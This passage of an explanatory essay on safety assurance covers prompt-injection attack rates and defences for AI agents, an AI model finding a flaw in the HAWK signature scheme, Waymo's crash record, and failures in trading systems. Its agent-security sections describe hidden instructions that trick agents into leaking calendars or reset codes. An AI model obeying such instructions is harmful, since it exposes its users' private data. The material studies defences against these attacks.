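A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. The middle column shows results from the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The right-hand column shows what would happen if each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success.

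| Attempts | Measured success | Independent attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured success rate rises more slowly than it would if each attempt were independent, perhaps because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Even so, an attacker with a hundred attempts succeeds more than half the time.

An attack's success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat describes tests of the next model, Opus 4.6, in which all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt, despite added safeguards.

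Later models have improved on some tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for attacks that use hidden instructions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* disputes the reassuring presentation of Anthropic's results and argues that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. Benchmarks can rank models, but a model with a good score may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried.

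### Separating commands from data

Models may always be vulnerable to instructions from untrusted sources, but designers can limit what happens when a model follows them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. It describes six designs, including the first three in the table. The fourth comes from *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025).

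| Design | How it works | What a hidden instruction can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan first | The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the text of a planned email, but not add a new action |
| Separate readers | An isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice | Get its own file counted as an invoice |
| Quarantined reader | One model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and another has tools but never sees the text | Corrupt the text that ordinary software later inserts into an email |
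| Restricted answers | The reader passes on only numbers, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list | Pass on a false answer |

All four designs leave some room for false data and restrict what the agent can do. An agent that has to plan before reading can't carry out a request such as "do whatever my boss's email asks", because the plan depends on the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees.

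*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that put controls outside the model. One of them, CaMeL, has the agent write a program before it reads untrusted data, then tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. CaMeL completed 77% of a benchmark's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens.

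Narisetty and colleagues tested another system, Progent, which checks every action against a list of permissions. It reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote to get round Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attacks. This is encouraging, but they tested only one small model and one handmade attack, and a more skilful attacker might do better.

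Engineers can replace some of this testing with a proof about the controls, as they can with a runtime monitor. Dongol (2026) does this in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, using about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs in Isabelle. Defining a leak is the first difficulty. Requiring that an agent's messages never depend on private data would be too strict, because an assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its owner is free.

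Dongol imagines a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys anything it reads. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker using hidden instructions can tell apart two possible values of the private data only when they could also do so by writing to the reference agent. If an email tricks the real agent into sending its owner's calendar, it still passes, because an honest meeting request would have obtained the same calendar from the reference agent. If an email tricks it into sending a password reset code, it fails, because the reference agent would never send the code.

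Dongol proves that any plan is relatively secure if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the controls have permanently withdrawn every tool that a hidden instruction could use. If they withdraw the tools later, the model could obey a hidden instruction in the meantime and send out private data that the agent already holds. The theorem holds for every pattern of obedience that is fixed in advance, provided that each hidden instruction triggers only one action. It allows the attacker to see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their exact timing.

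This theorem gives a much stronger guarantee than a benchmark score, but an agent that meets its conditions is less useful. For example, an assistant that loses its ability to send email when it opens the inbox cannot reply to anything. Relative security doesn't measure that loss, so an agent whose controls block every action would pass. The theorem doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. It also doesn't cover harm without a leak, such as hiding the email about a deadline.

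### HAWK and AI that finds weaknesses

AI has made it much easier to search for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's model Mythos Preview found a flaw in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was designed to remain secure against quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

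HAWK depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one, working for about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000, with mainly practical guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field.

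For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If each step took equally long, 2⁶⁴ steps would take about 28,000 years on the same server. Larger keys were still impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com later reported.

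A proof that a program implemented HAWK correctly would not have revealed this flaw, because the flaw was in the method itself. In terms of the braking theorem, φ included the claim that the lattice problem was hard enough at the chosen key size, which turned out to be false. Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit programming errors in almost every piece of software it tried, including several cryptographic libraries. AI can therefore look for mistakes both in a program and in the assumptions behind it.

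### Cheap attack and cheap proof

In 2015, Russell and colleagues were unsure whether progress in AI would make security easier or harder, but thought that from a cryptographic perspective it seemed to favour defenders. They didn't explain why, but one likely reason is that each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, while the defender's computer does only slightly more work.

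HAWK partly supports this guess. The attack still takes exponential time, so HAWK's designers could have restored the original security by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. The advantage that larger keys give defenders also depends on attackers not finding a shortcut, and AI is now good at finding shortcuts.

Defenders can use the same AI before attackers do. HAWK failed during a review meant to find such flaws before anyone relied on it. Defenders also benefit from proof, because one proof of memory safety rules out a whole class of attacks, no matter how many attackers search or how easily they can do it. As AI makes such proofs easier to produce, attackers will have to concentrate on the parts nobody has verified, such as the Lean runtime, where fuzzing of the verified zlib found a memory error.

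Defenders and attackers may both be limited less by checking results than by finding them. A computer can check a formal proof, and an attacker can check an attack by running it. Results that can't be checked in either way take more work. For example, Mythos Preview found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but the attack is still far too slow to check by running it. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

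For new software with a clear specification, making proofs easier probably helps defenders more than making attacks easier helps attackers. Systems already in use are harder to protect. An AI can find a flaw in days, but the Jeep recall took two years to reach nearly every car, and a proof about the next model of car would not have protected those already on the road. Attackers also keep the advantage over language-model agents that must read strangers' messages and then act freely, since nobody can prove that the language model won't follow a hidden instruction.

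Even a good fix takes time to spread. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010, when few websites had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of break-ins before safer defaults made the attacks rare.

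## The case for measured performance: autonomous vehicles

Proof, hazard analysis and attack testing all depend on what people thought to write down or try, and driving involves many situations that nobody listed. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, announced a recall (in this case, a software update) after a collision at an intersection. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed a police officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer. An earlier recall notice, *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it.

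Advocates of measured performance conclude that the best evidence of a car's safety is how often it crashes. A crash count includes harm from coding errors, wrong requirements and false assumptions, whether or not an engineer foresaw them. It also includes harm outside the specification, such as when the van hit the car from behind, which the braking theorem did not cover.

People already judge human drivers this way. Nobody has a specification of a human driver, let alone a proof that a driver meets one. A new driver passes a short test, and after that insurers and the police judge the driver by their record.

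Waiting for stronger evidence also leads to avoidable crashes if human drivers crash more than autonomous vehicles would. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release could prevent more harm. This argument works only if someone can show that the early cars are slightly safer, which requires a great many miles of driving.

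### The rule of three

Suppose that a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, and that its true rate is *r* deaths per mile. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is very close to e⁻ʳⁿ. A high rate makes a clean record unlikely, so the record counts against high rates. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

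e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3

The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians know this as the rule of three.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this method to self-driving cars. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet must drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires roughly a hundred deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release.

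Researchers had made a similar argument about aircraft software in 1993. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish this. By the rule of three, establishing it would take three billion hours without a failure, or 342 years for a thousand machines running continuously. Littlewood and Strigini added that, without other evidence, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours.

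Measurement is more practical for cars than for aircraft because the standard set by human drivers is much lower. At 30 mph, one death in 92 million miles is one in about three million hours, so a car can match human drivers with a failure rate about 300 times the aircraft limit.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Most of those miles came from serving the public after release, so passengers and other road users bore the risk while the evidence accumulated.

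Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which one of its cars hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the car was in a valid parking space. The comparison excludes freeways. The counts below follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals reflect only the randomness of Waymo's crashes, because the human figures cover billions of miles and add little uncertainty.

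| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These differences are too large for the obvious biases to explain, even though Waymo has an interest in the results of assessing its own product. For example, the police never hear about roughly a third of human drivers' injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious category if it cannot obtain the police report in time. If it had left out three serious crashes for this reason, the reduction in serious crashes would be 90% instead of 95%.

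Comparing autonomous vehicles with the average driver is also generous to the vehicles, because that average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo describes a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used a stricter standard, human drivers in recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

The improvement is smallest for rear-end collisions, where a car has limited control over whether the driver behind hits it. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

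The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. The institute removed duplicates and trivial scrapes from federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. Allowing for chance variation in those 64 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure.

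Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but they suggest that Waymo prevents injuries more reliably than minor collisions.

### Why the record does not settle deaths

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. With no deaths, Waymo would have nearly met Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles. But in January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a count of deaths regardless of fault must include the crash. That one death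 raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

The national rate is also a poor benchmark for driving on city streets because it includes country roads and freeways. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, saying it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

There is indirect evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. They have far fewer serious crashes, and their software doesn't speed or drive drunk. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make a lower death rate likely, but they would not reveal a rare fault, such as driving into a road crew at freeway speed, that kills people without first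 causing a series of lesser injuries.

### Updates, chosen streets, shared faults and attackers

Waymo keeps changing its software, so the 271 million miles were driven with many versions. Strictly, the rule of three applies to a single version, so the count should restart with every update. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the miles between them would weaken each comparison.

The mileage needed to show that a new software version is safer than human drivers depends on the harm being compared. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three a new version needs about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it does better. Waymo drives millions of miles a week. A comparison for serious injuries needs about 14 million miles without a serious injury crash, which is still feasible for a version that stays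 in use for a few months. For deaths, Waymo would have replaced the software long before it had driven enough miles to make the comparison.

Waymo's record over time is also reassuring. Using data up to October 2023, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%. That estimate rested on about three crashes in 7.14 million miles, so the advantage might have been luck. But the estimate for 38 times as many miles is 82%, so the advantage has lasted through years of updates. This is evidence for Waymo's way of developing software, though it doesn't guarantee that the next version will be as safe.

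Waymo also chooses where its cars drive. Its main cities get little or no snow, and it had driven too few freeway miles to include them in the comparison. Comparing its cars with local human drivers is fair for the streets they drive on, but does not justify extending the result to other streets. Waymo's adjustment for location also cannot account for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

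Human drivers mostly make their mistakes independently, but the cars in a fleet run much the same program and may make the same mistake together. On 18 May 2026, for example, seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The intervals in the table were calculated on the assumption that Waymo's crashes are independent. If one unusual situation can cause many crashes in a day, a long record with few or no crashes is weaker evidence than the formula implies. Shared software also makes problems easier to correct, since Waymo can withdraw the whole fleet from freeways at once and fix every car with one update.

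Measured performance is least useful for judging security against attackers, since ordinary driving had not exposed the weakness behind the Jeep takeover. Because Waymo's cars share software, an intruder who could reach one might reach thousands. Advocates of measured performance have to use security researchers' methods to assess this risk.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had built from a Volvo SUV killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

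The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 m away. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, a speed from which the car in the braking example needs 35 m to stop. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

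The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. It did not brake, because Uber had built in a one-second delay to prevent needless emergency stops. When the delay ended, it was too late to avoid her, and in that situation the software was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gently. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but the operator had been watching a television programme on a phone.

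The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators.

The Tempe crash was mainly a failure of validity. Uber added the delay to deal with the plastic bag problem, and the car carried it out as designed. The design assumed that an operator with almost nothing to do would keep watching the road, much as Boeing's design relied on an assumption about pilots. Security was not a factor, because nobody had tampered with the car.

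A record without deaths before the crash would have been weak evidence that Uber's test vehicles were safe. Uber had announced about two million test miles by the end of 2017. By the rule of three, two million miles without a death are compatible with a rate as high as 150 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 140 times the human rate. Hazard analysis could have identified, without any driving, that the software did not account for jaywalkers and that the operator might be distracted.

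### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo's most recent recalls show the problems that measurement can detect in a fleet already in service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring events in the table. Details of the autumn events come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

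| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | On six occasions, Waymo cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars, and resumes freeway trips on the 25th |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
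| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo later stops freeway trips nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo recalls 4,488 vehicles, with no final remedy yet |

None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so none would have appeared in the crash comparison even if it had included freeways. California's regulator nevertheless called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into places where people were working. Its judgement is compatible with the 82% reduction in injury crashes, which was measured on city streets over several years, because the regulator was responding to one kind of behaviour on freeways.

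The spring recall raises questions of both validity and verification. In some cases, according to the recall report, the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". This is a validity problem because the requirement itself was wrong. In other cases, the software failed to recognise the construction zone. That is a verification failure in the broad sense, since the cars did not do what Waymo intended, although without a formal definition of a construction zone, nobody could have proved in advance that the cars would recognise one. The recall over the hidden police officer also concerns validity if the designers assumed that an officer directing traffic stays in view.

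The June update also failed to end the problem, and Waymo has had the same trouble with school buses. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars might slow or stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then pass it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy on every affected car. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

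These cases support measuring performance in one respect, because driving exposed faults that Waymo's checks before release had missed. But Waymo could learn that its repairs had failed only by letting the cars drive near road crews and schoolchildren again. Counting dangerous behaviour as well as crashes provides evidence sooner, because cars break rules far more often than they hurt people.

Outsiders can do this only if companies publish their mileage. IIHS found that Waymo does so voluntarily and other companies do not. It attributed 50 reportable crashes to Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a crash rate for the company, which lost its California permits in 2023. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla's robotaxis based on three videos from social media. Without mileage, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the videos show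 a rare problem or a frequent one.

### Three standards for one car

The car industry divides safety work among three international standards, which roughly match the three questions.

| Standard | Source of the hazard | Example in the braking car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Electronics or software that malfunction | A programmer types 30 instead of 35, or a memory chip fails |
| ISO 21448 | A system that works as designed but is inadequate, or that people foreseeably misuse | The road is wet, or the car brakes hard for a plastic bag |
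| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attackers | An intruder sends false sensor reports over the car's network |

Under ISO 26262, first published in 2011, engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avert the harm. Higher grades require stricter development and testing. A driverless car has no driver who could avert the harm, which tends to raise the grades.

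ISO 26262 would have been little help in Tempe, where the main faults were in the design. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, is meant for that kind of hazard. Engineers list the situations in which a correctly working system could be dangerous, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, and change the design or restrict where the car may go. They also use simulation and road mileage to search for dangerous situations that nobody has listed yet.

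Under ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, engineers work out what an attacker might want, how the attacker could get in and how much harm would follow. They also keep looking for new weaknesses after the car goes on sale.

The same accident can fall under any of the three standards, depending on its cause. A car may hit a pedestrian because a camera cable has broken, because the camera works but the network doesn't recognise people in the rain, or because an attacker has replaced the camera's image. Separate teams often apply the three standards, so somebody has to check that one team's solution doesn't create a problem for another. For instance, a remote-update system lets Waymo repair its whole fleet in days, but it also gives attackers a valuable target.

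### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be "this car is acceptably safe on these streets in this weather". The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support directly. For the braking car, a proof would support the claim that the program orders full braking at 35 m. Track tests would support the claims about braking and response time, and attack tests would support the claim that nobody else can control the brakes.

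*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such evidence and calculates how far the total can be trusted. In one example, an emergency braking system uses the median reading from three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera relies on a neural network and has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are within the permitted error, so the median must be too, however wrong the camera is. Engineers can prove this and use their tests for other conditions.

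The rule of three shows how much this can help. Suppose that both guarantees apply in 80% of driving, and that engineers have time for 300 simulated runs. If they sample all driving and see no failures, they can bound the failure rate at 3/300, or 1%. If they use the 300 runs on the other 20% of driving and again see no failures, they can bound the rate there at 1%, which is 0.2% of all driving. Sampling all driving would take 1,500 runs to reach the same bound. The gain depends on the sensor makers' guarantees holding, on the 80% figure being accurate, and on the simulator resembling real roads.

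Dividing the argument into separate claims also makes updates easier to handle. Vin and colleagues point out that any change to a system invalidates earlier tests of the whole, but when the claims are separate, engineers need only recheck the parts that changed.

Safety cases have a weakness that formal proofs lack, because no machine can check whether a safety case's top-level argument is sensible, and the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed dangers that a careful study should have found.

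Waymo has the strongest crash record, but it decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, using a safety case and acceptance criteria. It uses crash data only afterwards, as a check. The failed repairs of 2026 suggest that its criteria for closed lanes and school buses were too weak. Waymo could also identify specific claims to correct from those failures, which it could not have done from a crash rate alone.

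### Rules on automated driving

International rules have moved towards the same combination of argument and measurement. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first binding rules on automated driving in 2020. They covered only lane-keeping in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, a limit the forum later raised to 130 km/h. A separate UN regulation requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft of much broader global rules for the forum to vote on that June. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, undergo a safety management audit, pass tests on tracks and public roads, and report on how their cars perform in service.

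Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds automated vehicles to the safety level of "careful and competent human drivers". Careful drivers crash less than average ones, so a company's vehicles could beat the average driver's crash rate and still fall short. The standard is hard to test with crash rates because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover. Waymo has the same difficulty with its model of an attentive, sober driver, and uses the model to judge performance in simulated emergencies instead of crash rates.

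In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government intervenes afterwards through inquiries and recalls. Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, after certifying that it met every applicable federal standard. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit of the evidence behind that certification, including how far it relied on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply.

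## How much assurance trading systems and weapons need

Russell and colleagues named trading systems and weapons, along with vehicles, as reasons for wanting high assurance. Much of the evidence about autonomous cars came from driving them and counting crashes. This method works less well for trading systems and weapons, because a single failure can do far more harm and ordinary use reveals less about future failures.

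How much assurance a system needs depends mainly on the harm it could do. Severe harm calls for more assurance, and so does harm that nobody can undo. Speed matters because the total harm is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time until somebody stops it, so a fast system can do great damage before anyone understands what is happening. A system also needs more assurance if it endangers bystanders, who never agreed to the risk, than if it endangers only people who did, such as test pilots.

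| | City taxi | Trading program | Weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Usually a few people hurt | A firm's collapse, losses across a market | Many deaths, possibly a wider war |
| Speed | Seconds | Thousands of orders a second | Seconds to minutes |
| Can people undo it? | Not deaths or serious injuries | Sometimes, because exchanges can cancel trades | No |
| Who bears the risk without consenting? | Other road users | Other investors | Civilians and friendly forces |

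A fleet of autonomous taxis produces good evidence about its safety because it makes millions of similar trips, and minor crashes often give warning of worse ones. A trading program's record is weaker evidence. The program may run for years without trouble and then lose more in an hour than it ever earned, and it trades against other programs whose owners keep changing them. Weapons get their real test only in war, against enemies who adapt to them, and armed forces keep many of the results secret.

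### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs what went wrong.

The error was in a program that received customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled, and they did not retest the function.

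In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a program called Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. When flagged orders reached the eighth server the next week, they set off Power Peg, which made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

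Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had designed these emails as alarms and nobody acted on them. The program did not compare the orders going out with the orders coming in. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block further orders. At that morning's average pace, an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect within about a second.

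Staff also made the problem worse. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, so the flagged orders set off Power Peg on those servers too.

This was a failure of verification in the broad sense, because the system did not do what Knight intended, and nobody had tampered with it. A proof about the new code would not have helped by itself, because it would have depended on every server running that code, and the eighth was running different code. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the error.

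The program had traded successfully for years and handled at least 1% of all US share trading, but that record contained no evidence about Power Peg, which had not run since 2003.

### The flash crash

Knight's software was faulty, but a market can also fail when every program in it works as intended. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down by about 4% fell a further 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the episode that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

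They traced the start to a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule was meant to stop the fund from selling faster than the market could absorb, on the assumption that high volume means many willing buyers.

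High-speed trading programs made that assumption false. They bought contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume without adding any lasting buyers. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

A simplified calculation shows how this can feed on itself. Suppose that ordinary investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so the fund's program sells 900 in the next minute. If each of those 900 changes hands 11 times, the total volume is 10,000 + 11 × 900 = 19,900, and the program now sells 1,791. A minute later it sells 2,673. If *s* is the number it sells in one minute, the number in the next is

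0.09 × (10,000 + 11*s*) = 900 + 0.99*s*

Sales keep rising although no new buyer has appeared. If each contract changed hands 12 times, the multiplier would be 1.08 instead of 0.99, and sales would keep growing until the fund had nothing left to sell.

Other firms' programs then stopped trading, as designed, because prices were moving too fast. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses removed most of the remaining buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be filled. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic mechanism at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

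CME, the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on the fund, whose sales made up less than 9% of the volume while its program was running. Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, manipulated the market that day by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, to make others believe that prices would fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though how much he contributed to the crash remains in dispute.

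Whatever the balance of causes, proving each program correct separately would not have guaranteed an orderly market, even if one of those proofs showed that the fund's program sold at 9% of volume. That guarantee would require a proof about all the programs together, and no firm knows what its competitors' programs do.

### Limits, tests and kill switches

Regulators have therefore concentrated on limiting the damage a program can do. The main US rule for brokers, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010, so it already applied to Knight. The EU rules come from MiFID II, a 2014 law on financial markets, and a detailed regulation on algorithmic trading that took effect in 2018.

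| | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits before an order is sent | Brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look erroneous or duplicated | Firms must limit the price, value and size of orders and the number of messages |
| Testing | Exchanges must test their critical systems, while brokers have guidance from FINRA, the industry's own regulator | Firms must test programs before use, separately from live trading, and stress-test their systems every year |
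| Kill switch | FINRA advises brokers to be able to disable a program quickly | Firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once |
| Sudden price moves | Price bands for each share, and market-wide halts when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% | Trading venues must be able to halt or limit trading |

A pre-trade limit is a runtime monitor that adds up a program's orders and refuses the next one when the total gets too high. The backup is simple because the program can stop trading. But stopping leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought, and when many firms stopped together during the flash crash, too few buyers remained and prices fell further.

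A limit also has to be connected and set low enough. Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate required by the rule, but it was wrongly worded and certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule. In 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion but passed the other $189 billion to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

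### A ranking rule that goes round in circles

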